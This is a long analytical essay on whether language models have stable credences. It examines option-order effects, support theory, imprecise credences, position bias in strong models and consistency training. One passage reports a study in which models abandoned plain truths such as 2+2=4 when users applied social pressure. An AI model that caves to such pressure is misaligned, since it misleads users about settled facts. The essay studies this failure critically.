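Interpretationists have more difficulty accommodating an order effect that differs from question to question, like the one that remained in the compressed Qwen model after averaging log-probabilities, because a single α for each ordering cannot account for it. They could call the remainder noise, but repeating the same prompt would reproduce it, and answers under the same ordering might share it. Those answers would then agree more closely than z predicts, which violates the assumption that answers are independent once z is fixed.

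### The model or the conversation

Even if one number predicts a set of answers, we still have to say whose belief it is. A model is a fixed set of parameters, and each conversation gives those parameters a particular text to process. Smolin and Wilder measured how much the text matters by having Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases per domain. They sampled five pieces of reasoning for each case and then five stated probabilities after each piece. The reasoning did not have to settle on a number.

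About half of the variance in the probabilities for a case depended on which reasoning the model wrote before answering. For example, if the probabilities reported for one patient had a standard deviation of 0.14, the underlying averages for different pieces of reasoning would have a standard deviation of about 0.10. The case and the model's parameters were the same throughout, so these differences came from the text the model happened to produce.

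In another experiment, they collected all 16 answers after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Answers given after the same piece of reasoning usually predicted each other better than they predicted answers given after a different piece, sometimes by a wide margin. But even predictions from one piece of reasoning to another were typically better than chance. The model thus seems to start each conversation with similar beliefs, which then diverge as it reasons.

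Philosophers disagree about which of these to treat as the believer. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes "quasi-beliefs" to virtual entities tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin, in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), defend two further candidates based on *personas*, the characters a model adopts to suit the context, such as a helpful assistant. One is a persona within one running instance, and the other is a persona across the whole model.

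The choice affects the invariance argument, which assumes a single believer with one credence at a time. Researchers normally present each ordering in a new conversation. If each conversation has its own beliefs, a probability of 0.83 for Canberra under one ordering and 0.64 under another may belong to two believers, in which case they do not contradict each other.

This reply has two drawbacks. When a model reasons differently in two conversations, it considers different arguments, which can justify different credences, but changing only the order of four cities does not give it different arguments to consider. We would also no longer be able to speak of the model's credence that Canberra is the capital, only of its credence within a conversation that contains a certain list.

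The branching method could test whether such conversation-level beliefs exist. A researcher would show the model one ordering of the options, then ask for a letter, a stated probability and several bets, each in a separate branch so that the answers couldn't influence each other. The researcher would then repeat this for the other orderings. If the stated probability and the bets fell along with the letter probability, the order would have changed the belief in that conversation. If they stayed the same, one belief would explain them under every ordering, and the letter would be a poor measure of it.

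## The view that the probabilities are imprecise or made up on the spot

People's probability judgements also change with the wording of a question, yet psychologists and philosophers still say that people have credences. Both can be true if a credence is a range of probabilities instead of a single number, or if a person has no number in mind until someone asks for one. Either explanation could also apply to a language model whose answer probabilities depend on the order of the options.

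### Describing an event in more detail

In an experiment on causes of death in the United States, participants put the chance that a death was due to cancer at 18%, to a heart attack at 22% and to any other natural cause at 33%, for a total of 73%. Other participants put the chance of death from a natural cause at only 58%, although those three categories cover all natural causes.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained such results by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. Each description has a degree of support s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

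$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

This has the same form as rescaling the probabilities of two answer letters. "Homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" describes the same event as "homicide", but it *unpacks* the event into parts. The theory assumes that unpacking generally adds support, and that judging the parts separately adds more:

$$s(\text{homicide}) \le s(\text{by acquaintance or stranger}) \le s(\text{by acquaintance}) + s(\text{by stranger})$$

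Suppose "homicide" and "accident" each have a support of 3, so the judged probability of homicide is 0.5. If unpacking "homicide" raises its support to 4, its probability rises to 4/7, or 0.57. If we instead unpack "accident" and its support rises to 4, the probability of homicide falls to 3/7, or 0.43. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed both kinds of change.

Later experiments found exceptions to support theory. Unpacking an event into unlikely examples can lower its judged probability. For example, students gave "death from a natural cause" a higher probability than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". Support theory also implies that the probabilities of a claim and its denial sum to 1, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums both above and below 1 in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. People can therefore fail the same negation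 test that Qwen3.8-27B failed.

### Counting the possibilities

A description can also suggest how many possibilities there are. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked some people how probable it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, that it will be or that it won't. They asked others how probable it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Someone who knows nothing about the weather and divides the probability equally would answer 1/2 to the first question and 1/7 to the second. Fox and Rottenstreich call this equal division an *ignorance prior* and the dependence of people's answers on it *partition dependence*.

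A small study asked three questions, each worded to suggest either many possibilities or just two. Among the 53 people who received the wordings that suggested many possibilities, 49% of answers matched the corresponding equal division, compared with 19% among the 41 people who received the two-way wordings.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of these studies with 603 Americans, who each saw only one type of wording. The table shows four of their five probability questions.

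| Question | Equal division, two-way wording | Equal division, many-way wording | Median answer, two-way wording | Median answer, many-way wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday as the hottest day | 50% | 14% | 24% | 15% |
| One company among 30 in a stock index | 50% | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| A weather event covering five of seven possibilities | 50% | 71% | 60% | 71% |
| A candidate's success in a job application | 50% | 10% | 70% | 50% |

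All four medians moved in the predicted direction, although the difference on the stock question could be due to chance. The effects were mostly smaller than in the original studies. The wording mattered on the job question even though participants had relevant evidence from part of a recommendation letter.

The wording had less effect on choices than on stated probabilities. In the original study, 23% of people chose a risky bet under the two-way wording and 11% under the other. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, with no clear difference.

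These are differences between groups, so they don't show how far one person's answer would move. Ding and Feldman did ask each participant for the probability that the event would happen and then for the probability that it would not. The two averages summed to about 100% in nine of ten cases and to 93.5% in the other, the stock question in its many-way wording. Some language models also gave much more coherent probabilities when asked related questions in the same dialogue.

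### Survey answers from people and models

People who fill in written surveys tend to choose options near the top of a list, which survey researchers call *primacy bias*. They also tend to agree with the statements they read, and they may answer differently when a question says "forbidden" instead of "not allowed". People who are more confident in their opinions are less affected by such changes.

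Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether models show the same patterns. They made 2,578 pairs of questions from American opinion surveys. In some pairs, the two versions differed in a way that sways people, such as a reversed list of options. In others, they differed only in typos or scrambled letters within words, which previous research suggested would not affect people's answers. Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families answered each version 50 times.

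No model matched the human pattern for all five biases, and typos or scrambled letters significantly changed the answers of every model. The chat versions of Llama 2, which were further trained on human feedback, reacted less than the base versions to changes that sway people, but they generally reacted more to typos and scrambling, with effects 81% larger on average. In seven of the nine models, uncertainty about the original question did not predict how far the answers moved.

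In later tests on 41 checkpoints, Ok and colleagues found that answers changed mostly where the two leading options were close. Models may therefore be more like people in how uncertainty affects their answers than Tjuatja and colleagues found, though exam questions and opinion surveys may not produce the same effects. Tjuatja and colleagues also did not give people the altered questions and compared the models only with the direction of known human effects, so their results cannot show whether models' answers move further than people's.

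*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) used letter probabilities to measure how 43 models answered 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. Most people answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months, while answers about sex are almost evenly split. But each base model (one not further trained to follow instructions) spread its probability about as evenly on one question as on the other.

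All the models had a substantial bias involving the letter A. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled letters and positions separately, the preference for A tended to be stronger than the preference for the first option, particularly in small models. This differs from primacy bias in people, which concerns position. One possible cause is that "A" often begins an English sentence. "I" does so even more often, and when it replaced B as a label, small models preferred I to A. With labels that are about equally common, such as R, S and N, label bias became somewhat rarer but position bias increased.

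When averaged over the option orders, the base models' probabilities were nearly equal for every option, whatever the question. This is consistent with an ignorance prior, but also with a model that chooses only by letter. The averages for models trained to follow instructions varied more between questions, but GPT-4's answers were closer to the census figures than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

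### A credence as a range of probabilities

Someone may give heads a probability of 0.5 both for a well-tested coin and for a coin they know nothing about. An *imprecise credence*, which is a set of probabilities, can express the difference. The set might contain only values very close to 0.5 for the tested coin and range from 0.1 to 0.9 for the unknown one. The ends of the range are the lower and upper probabilities.

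Philosophers and statisticians use sets of probabilities where evidence is scarce, vague or conflicting. Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, criticised an account of how people use base rates, partly for paying too little attention to the possibility that probability judgements are indeterminate. Tversky and Koehler extended support theory to lower and upper probabilities.

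An imprecise credence gives less guidance about bets than a precise one. Consider a ticket that pays $1 if Canberra is the capital of Australia. Someone with a credence of exactly 0.7 should buy it at any price below $0.70 and sell it at any price above. Someone whose credence runs from 0.64 to 0.83 should buy below $0.64 and sell above $0.83, but may refuse to do either at prices in between.

This freedom can lead that person to miss a certain profit. Suppose a seller offers them the Canberra ticket for $0.70 and later offers, for $0.25, a ticket that pays $1 if Canberra is not the capital. Their probability that the second ticket will pay runs from 0.17 to 0.36, so they may refuse both offers. Yet the two tickets together cost $0.95 and are certain to pay $1. A person with a precise credence would always buy at least one of them. A defender of imprecise credences can reply that every probability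 in the set would favour buying both tickets if they were offered together.

On this view, a language model's probabilities of 0.83 under one option order and 0.64 under another would be two values from a single range. The model's credence would be that range under both orders, so the two numbers would not contradict each other. But a person with this range need not buy a ticket for $0.83 and sell an identical one for $0.64. A bettor who followed the letter probabilities would do both and be certain to lose $0.19, even if each price were permissible and the option order merely selected one.

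A more serious problem is that the width of the range may have nothing to do with the evidence. In the invented rotation example, the probability of w ran from 0.227 to 0.625 only because the letters had different priors, although its content probability was exactly 0.5. The two coins make the problem clearer. Suppose a question has the options "heads" and "tails", and the letter A adds 1 to the logit of whichever option it labels. If the content probability of heads is 0.5, the answer probability is

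$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} \approx 0.73 \text{ under A} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{1}} \approx 0.27 \text{ under B}$$

The range is 0.27 to 0.73 for both the well-tested coin and the unknown one, so it doesn't reflect the difference that imprecise credences are meant to express. The same bias also gives a narrower range for probabilities further from 0.5, even with the same amount of evidence.

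A real model might behave differently. A researcher could describe both coins to it, rotate the options and measure how much the probability varies for each coin. Less variation for the well-tested coin would be some evidence for the imprecise reading. The question about radiators suggests the opposite, since Phi-3-mini's probability for "heat" varied widely even though the question was about basic science.

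The range also depends on how many prompts the researcher tries. Adding a prompt can widen the gap between the lowest and highest probabilities but can never narrow it. Suppose that the log-odds vary between equivalent prompts like draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, centred on a probability of 0.7. The ends of the range would typically be near these values:

| Number of prompts | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
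|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 24 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.89 |

Limiting the prompts to the 24 orderings of four options would give a definite range of probabilities, but there is no good reason to exclude other labels or paraphrases that preserve the meaning. A researcher could instead report the range of the middle 90% of the probabilities, which would stabilize as prompts were added. But that range would depend on the mix of prompts, so the researcher would have to justify the mix. The invariance argument raised the same difficulty about choosing a single prompt.

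### A number made when the question is put

The other possibility is that people often have no probability in mind until they need one. According to Fox and Levav's *Partition–Edit–Count*, people typically work out a conditional probability by dividing the situation into events that seem interchangeable, removing those that the information rules out, counting the rest and reporting a ratio. Someone who knows that a meeting will be on a weekday, but not on Monday, would list the five weekdays, cross out Monday and give Friday a probability of 1/4. If the question grouped the days differently, the count could change. In Fox and Levav's experiments, the grouping of events, small changes of wording and irrelevant information all influenced people's answers.

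Evidence can contribute to the number as well. The job question in Ding and Feldman's study had medians of 70% and 50%. We would get both figures if people averaged the equal division with a judgement of 90% based on the letter:

$$\frac{50 + 90}{2} = 70 \qquad\qquad \frac{10 + 90}{2} = 50$$

Other formulas could fit two medians, but this one shows how a stable judgement of the evidence can lead to different answers. Participants may not have had either 70% or 50% in mind before they read the question.

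A language model computes a new distribution for every prompt, so in one sense its answer probabilities are always made up on the spot. That alone doesn't prevent it from having credences. Few people have memorised the product of 17 and 24, but anyone who can multiply will get 408 however we ask. If a model likewise produced the same probability however we asked, we could call its disposition to do so a credence. It is harder to attribute a credence to the model when the format affects the probability, as it does when the model's prior for an option letter or the order of unlikely options changes the result.

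This view explains the shifts, but perhaps too easily, because a theory that lets any format have any effect fits almost every result. It also has to explain why answers agree as much as they do. In small Qwen3 models, averaging over separate sets of orderings gave the same option for more than 80% of questions. In Smolin and Wilder's study, one latent number predicted much of strong models' statements and choices across 16 different prompts. If models construct their answers on the spot, they must use information that stays much the same between prompts.

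This view makes it hard to judge whether a model reports its confidence honestly. Suppose a model states 80% confidence, but no number existed before the question and another format would have led to 60%. Then there is no earlier confidence for the report to match. We could still check whether the model acts on the 80% later in the same conversation, or whether 80% of such answers are right, but a model could pass both checks without having had a settled degree of confidence beforehand. It might be more accurate for the model to report that one option seems more likely than another, or that the figure depends on how the user asks.

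Asking a model for a range of probabilities could help distinguish the two views. A model with an imprecise credence should give roughly the same lower and upper probabilities under every option order, while a model that makes up its numbers as it answers may give different ones.

### What the human comparison can settle

How much a probability can vary and still count as a credence depends on what we use it for. If the threshold for screening were one third, a model that gave a disease a probability of 0.6 in one format and 0.8 in another would recommend screening both times. A model that gave 0.2 and 0.4 would recommend it only in the second format, although the difference between its probabilities is the same.

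Rewording a question shifts people's answers by a roughly similar amount. In Ding and Feldman's four questions, it moved the median answer by 5 to 20 percentage points, and the average difference between equivalent wordings for Qwen3.8-27B, 10.6 percentage points, is within that range. If people have credences about the weather or a stranger's job application despite such shifts, a shift of this size cannot by itself show that a model has none.

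But that tolerance applies to questions on which people had little or no evidence. The experiments give no reason to expect that an adult who knows what radiators do would become unsure if someone reordered the options. Moving "electrical" to a new position changed the probability Phi-3-mini assigned to it by about 0.55.

The cause of an instability also matters. Unpacking "natural causes" may remind people of illnesses they had overlooked, and a list of seven days may change which alternatives they compare. In both cases, the wording affects what they think about. A preference for the letter A is unrelated to the question. It is more like a habit of ticking the top box on a form, which we would treat as a fault in the survey rather than part of what the respondent believes.

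People also seem to protect some beliefs better than models do. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) challenged eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 on five plain truths, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The user offered no evidence, only appeals to friendship or general doubts about what a model can know. Across the models and statements, some conversations ended with the model abandoning the truth or suspending judgement, although some of the newer models held out longer. This is a failure of resilience, not invariance. Sokol and colleagues base their expectation about people on earlier research, which suggests that people usually keep such beliefs even when they cannot answer a challenge. They did not test people in the same conversations.

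The findings about people therefore undermine one argument against attributing credences to models, which is that anything with credences must give an event the same probability however it is described. They don't make the shifts rational. Giving one event two probabilities because it is worded differently is a mistake, even if a common one. The findings also don't give us a reason to attribute credences to models. We attribute credences to people despite these mistakes because credences help explain much else that people do, such as whether they carry an umbrella or trust their brakes. We would need similar evidence about models.

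## Whether the instability disappears in stronger models or in free-text answers

Many of the largest order effects were found in models that are small or several years old, and most of the tests made the model answer with a single letter. The instability could therefore disappear as models improve, or when they can answer in their own words. If so, it would be weak evidence about whether language models can have credences.

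### Reordering compared with repeating

Ok and colleagues gave 535 MMLU questions to three recent closed models. They asked each question in all four rotations of the answer options and told the model to reply with one letter. The flip rate was 0.036 for gpt-6.1-sol, 0.116 for gpt-5.6-terra and 0.342 for gpt-6-luna.

Some of these flips would occur even if the order had no effect. Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1 in every order, and software draws its answer from those probabilities. Two answers to the same prompt then differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The chance that four answers are not all the same is

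$$1 - 0.9^4 - 0.1^4 \approx 0.34$$

A model with constant probabilities could therefore have a flip rate as high as gpt-6-luna's. The open-weight tests avoid this problem because they take the most probable letter instead of sampling one.

Ok and colleagues measured the noise by asking every question a second time in its original order. They compared pairs of answers in both cases, because four answers have more chances to differ than two.

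| Model | Disagreement, same order twice | Disagreement, two different orders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0.017 | 0.016 | −0.001 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 0.062 | 0.067 | +0.005 |
| gpt-6-luna | 0.168 | 0.210 | +0.042 |

Of the three models, only gpt-6-luna clearly changes its answer more often when the options are reordered than when the same question is asked again. For the other two, the rates are about the same.

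This is good news for the stability of their answers, but the test is not very sensitive to changes in probability. Suppose only two options are in play, and the first has a probability of p in one order and q in another. Answers to the two prompts disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Repeats disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) in the first order and 2q(1 − q) in the second. Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates leaves

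$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - p(1-p) - q(1-q) = (p-q)^2$$

If Canberra's probability fell from 0.83 to 0.64, this difference would be only 0.036. The 0.042 observed for gpt-6-luna would correspond to a typical shift of about 0.2 per question. This estimate is rough because the repeats covered only one order and some questions have more than two plausible options. For gpt-6.1-sol, a shift of 0.05 on every question would add only 0.0025 to the disagreement, too little to detect with 535 questions.

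Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities, changes its answer much more often when the options are reordered than when the same request is repeated. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated 493 requests to choose between two statements, and Jev picked the same winner in 98.6% of them. Swapping the two statements changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. Jev favoured the second statement in the first study and showed almost no preference for either position in the other, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on the question.

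### What a high score can hide

Accurate models change their answers less often, and leading models now answer most benchmark questions correctly. In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) examined how this affects measurements of position bias. For each of four closed models and five MMLU subjects, Tamba tested whether accuracy varied with the position of the right answer more than chance would explain.

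The test worked only at middling accuracies, because a model that scores above about 95% makes too few errors to test. The 24,000 requests come to 1,200 per model and subject, so a model with 98% accuracy would make 24 errors per subject, spread over four positions. Tamba concludes that when the strongest models show no position bias on MMLU, we should treat their bias as unmeasurable, not absent.

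*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* has a similar limitation. The study varied the prompt. It also shuffled the five options of its 1,037 law school admission questions and, separately, asked each question five times in the original order. The table shows five of the eight models tested.

| Model | Accuracy, original order (%) | Accuracy, shuffled (%) | Questions that changed between right and wrong | Same answer in all five repeats (%) |
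|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 5 | 92.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 11 | 91.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.2 | 64 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.5 | 308 | 35.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 63.1 | 259 | 44.6 |

No model's accuracy changed significantly. The two small models changed on many individual questions, but about as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The study attributes these changes to chance because they balance. They would also balance if option order had caused all of them, because a random shuffle moves correct answers to favoured positions about as often as to unfavoured ones.

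The repeats are better evidence. The 7B model's five answers were not all the same for 65% of the questions. For each of those questions, at least four of the ten possible pairs of answers differed, so on average two repeats disagreed on at least 26% of all the questions. Shuffling moved 30% of the questions between right and wrong, which is also a lower limit on how often the answer changed, because it leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. The two figures therefore don't show how much changing the order added to the variation between repeats.

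Shuffling the options had almost no effect on which questions GPT-5 got right. The model may have no preference for any letter or position, or it may have one that rarely matters because it knows the answers. With two options, a preference for the letter A that moves the correct answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.73 when that answer is labeled A, or to 0.27 when it is labeled B, would move a probability of 0.999 only to 0.9996 or 0.997. We would need thousands of answers to notice such a small change.

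Almost any method will measure a credence close to certainty on questions that are easy for a model. Tests of whether a strong model's intermediate credences are stable need to use questions on which it is uncertain.

### Strong models on harder questions

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters with every correct answer moved to A, then to B, C and D. The table shows the gap between the best and worst accuracy, in percentage points. In the last two columns, the prompt asked the model to think step by step before answering.

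| Model | English, direct answer | English, reasoning first | Chinese, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Larger models generally had smaller gaps, but size alone did not remove the effect. DeepSeek-V4, the largest model whose size is known, still had a gap of 8.1 points when it answered directly. GPT-5.2 was nearly even across the letters in English but not on the Chinese version of the benchmark. Translation changes more than the difficulty of a question, so we can't attribute the whole gap to uncertainty. The GPT-5.2 result does show that a model that looks unbiased under one set of conditions can have a large bias under another.

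Adding options also makes a task harder. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) asked models to find the one sentence in a list that contained a spelling error. With 100 sentences, performance fell sharply and the models relied on position instead. Control prompts with added padding showed that text length was not the main cause. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which used up to 160 options, the models chose options near the front more often as the list grew, although the correct answers were evenly spread. A similar shift appeared when the numbering ran backwards, so the models were favouring early positions rather than low numbers.

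*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) removed the question from legal multiple-choice items and showed models only the options. If a model ignores what the options say, its accuracy when the right answer is in a given position equals the share of answers it gives to that position, so its accuracies for the four positions sum to 1. Nova Pro's summed to 1.085, an average of 27.1%, which is not clearly different from the 25% expected from guessing, but the model did favour certain positions. Another model had almost no preference for any position and was the best at recognising the right answer from the options alone. Removing the question therefore doesn't always expose a position bias, though this second model still had some information from the options.

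*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) used video questions and found a clear bias towards early options only in its weakest model. Among the capable models, the more accurate ones were not less biased, which suggests that the bias drops at a threshold of capability rather than declining gradually. In contrast, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) had eight decision models of the same type as Jev judge other models' answers. All eight had a position bias, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order.

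The evidence so far supports only the limited claim that option order rarely changes a strong model's answer to a question it can answer well. A researcher could better test the model's credences by asking many questions repeatedly in one order, selecting those on which its answers split, and then collecting new answers to them in the original order and in others. The new answers are needed because some questions would have been selected only because their first answers happened to split more than usual.

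### Answering in words

A model's most probable first letter can differ from the option it chooses in its full written answer. Wang and colleagues compared the two in *Look at the Text*. Where the two often disagreed, the written answers were more stable than the first letters when the question or the order of the options changed. Where the two disagreed on more than half of the questions, the written answers were also more stable under reordering than letter probabilities corrected with PriDe.

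Much of the instability in those models therefore came from measuring their answers by first-token probabilities. A model that has learned to open with a phrase such as "The correct answer is" gives the letters little probability as first tokens, and small differences between them may be unrelated to the answer it then writes. But a written answer shows only which option the model chose, so a probability would still have to come from repeated samples or a stated percentage.

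A written answer can still depend on the options if the model sees them first. Hanna and Feng tested a two-stage version of their method that hides the options until the model has answered, then uses a language model instead of software to match the answer to an option. They also tried the usual format with an instruction to reason first. The table shows MMLU results for three of their four models, with changes in percentage points relative to answering directly.

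| Model | Flip rate, direct (%) | Change in flip rate, two-stage | Change in accuracy, two-stage | Change in flip rate, reasoning first | Change in accuracy, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.3 | −7.6 | −0.3 | −7.2 | +7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | +0.5 | −5.8 | +2.5 | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.7 | −5.3 | +0.3 | −1.5 | +6.5 |

Two-stage answering helped GPT-4.1 mini considerably, but about 13% of its answers still flipped. The first prompt contained no options, so their order could not have affected the first answer. Apart from any variation between repeated requests, the flips must come from the matching step. If the model writes "Canberra" and Canberra is on the list, the match is easy. If its answer is not on the list, the matcher has to pick the nearest option, and the order may affect which one it picks.

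This lends some support to the view that the letter is a faulty report, since an answer can be fixed before the model sees the options and still lead to different letters. It doesn't show that the first answer expresses a credence, because any model, with or without beliefs, will tend to give the same answer to an identical prompt at temperature 0. The method also doesn't address the effects of rewording the question.

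### Reasoning before the answer

In the English tests by Li and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning reduced the accuracy gap in most models. They tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in long-reasoning mode and describe models trained for such reasoning as nearly immune to position bias. Hanna and Feng's results show that measuring the accuracy gap is not enough to establish this, because answers can remain unstable while the changes even out across positions. When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned first, the spread of its accuracy across the positions of the correct answer fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points, but its answers still flipped on 53% of the questions.

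Reasoning can make position bias worse on choices with no correct answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated how strongly four small models favoured one position in economic choices. When the models had to explain their reasoning first, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. It went from 0.31 to −1.14 for Qwen3 8B, reversing the preference.

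The length of the reasoning may matter too. NeuronFeed, a news site, reports on a study of 13 combinations of models and reasoning methods. In 12 of them, position bias was greater when the reasoning was longer, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The full DeepSeek-R1 model had an average bias score of 0.019 overall, but 0.071 on the quarter of answers with the longest reasoning. Harder questions probably lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also cut the reasoning off at different points and had the model continue. In a 7-billion-parameter version of R1, the share of continuations that moved to the option in the favoured position rose from 16% for early cuts to 32% for late ones.

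*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested other biases by giving seven models short scenarios in a neutral version and one designed to bias the choice. No model's bias reliably shrank as it reasoned for longer. But GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions largely lacked framing effects in Smolin and Wilder's study, so whether strong models show these biases may depend on the task.

Even when reasoning makes answers stable, it changes what the letter probability measures. Let r be a piece of reasoning that the model might write before its answer. The overall probability of answering B is

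$$P(B \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{prompt})\,P(B \mid \text{prompt}, r)$$

Suppose a model's reasoning ends with "so the answer is Canberra" in 80% of runs and "so the answer is Sydney" in the rest. The letter for Canberra has a probability of 0.99 after the first conclusion and 0.01 after the second. Its overall probability is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794, but a researcher who reads it after a single run will see either 0.99 or 0.01. These numbers mostly measure how faithfully the model copies a conclusion already in the text, not how much its conclusions vary between runs. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes a related problem in studies that insert errors into a model's reasoning to see whether the answer follows them, where much of the apparent effect came from how the answer was read out.

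The order of the options can still affect the result by changing the reasoning the model writes. If the share of reasoning that favours Canberra fell from 80% to 60% when Sydney came first, the letter probability after each piece of reasoning would still be 0.99 or 0.01, and only repeated runs would reveal the shift. If the credence belongs to the model before it reasons, the share of answers over many runs is therefore the more natural measure. If it belongs to a single conversation, a stated percentage is more informative than the letter, because a model that concludes Canberra is probably right can write 80% even when its letter probability would be 0.99.

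### Training a model to ignore the order

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer in every order. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* adapts a standard form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes a group of answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. It works as follows:

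1. Put each question in five orders: the four rotations and the reverse of the original list.
2. Have the model write several answers to each of the five prompts.
3. Give each answer +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, with small adjustments for length and format.
4. Add a consistency reward of +λ if the answer picks the option chosen most often over all five orders, and −λ if it doesn't or if there is a tie.
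5. Subtract the average reward of the whole group from each answer's reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation.

This substantially reduced selection bias in three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while performance remained high. The tests used all 24 orders of four-option questions, including 19 that were not used in training, so the models had learned more than how to respond to the five training orders.

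The consistency reward does not depend on the truth. Suppose a model answers the question about Australia 20 times, with 12 answers for Sydney, eight for Melbourne and none for Canberra. If we leave out length and format, each Sydney answer earns −1 + λ and each Melbourne answer −1 − λ. The average is −1 + 0.2λ and the standard deviation is 0.98λ. After step 5, the Sydney answers score

$$\frac{(-1+\lambda) - (-1+0.2\lambda)}{0.98\lambda} \approx 0.82$$

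and the Melbourne answers score about −1.22. The λ cancels, so even a small consistency reward pushes the model firmly towards Sydney, unless λ is so small that the method treats the rewards as equal. If some of the answers had been right, and λ was below 1, the correct answer would have earned more than any wrong one. When every answer is wrong, training can make the most popular error stable.

Invariance that comes from training can still be evidence that a model has credences. People also learn that rearranging a question doesn't change it, and we don't deny them credences for that reason. But the training weakens the evidence, because a model rewarded for consistent answers may have learned to settle on one option whatever its confidence.

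The method may even remove information about confidence. It can be reasonable to be 60% sure of one option and 40% sure of another, but if a model's sampled answers split 60 to 40, the consistency reward penalises the minority answer until the split disappears. The answers would then be completely stable, and their shares would suggest certainty. The model might still state 60% when asked, but its sampled answers would no longer show this.

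A training target for probabilities would avoid this. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) defines a model as fully insensitive to order when it gives each option the same probability in every order, so a model that always split 60 to 40 between the same two options would qualify. For any target, the useful evidence would come from readouts that the training did not reward. If a model trained only on letters also stated more consistent percentages and accepted the same bets under every order, the training would have changed more than how it picks a letter.
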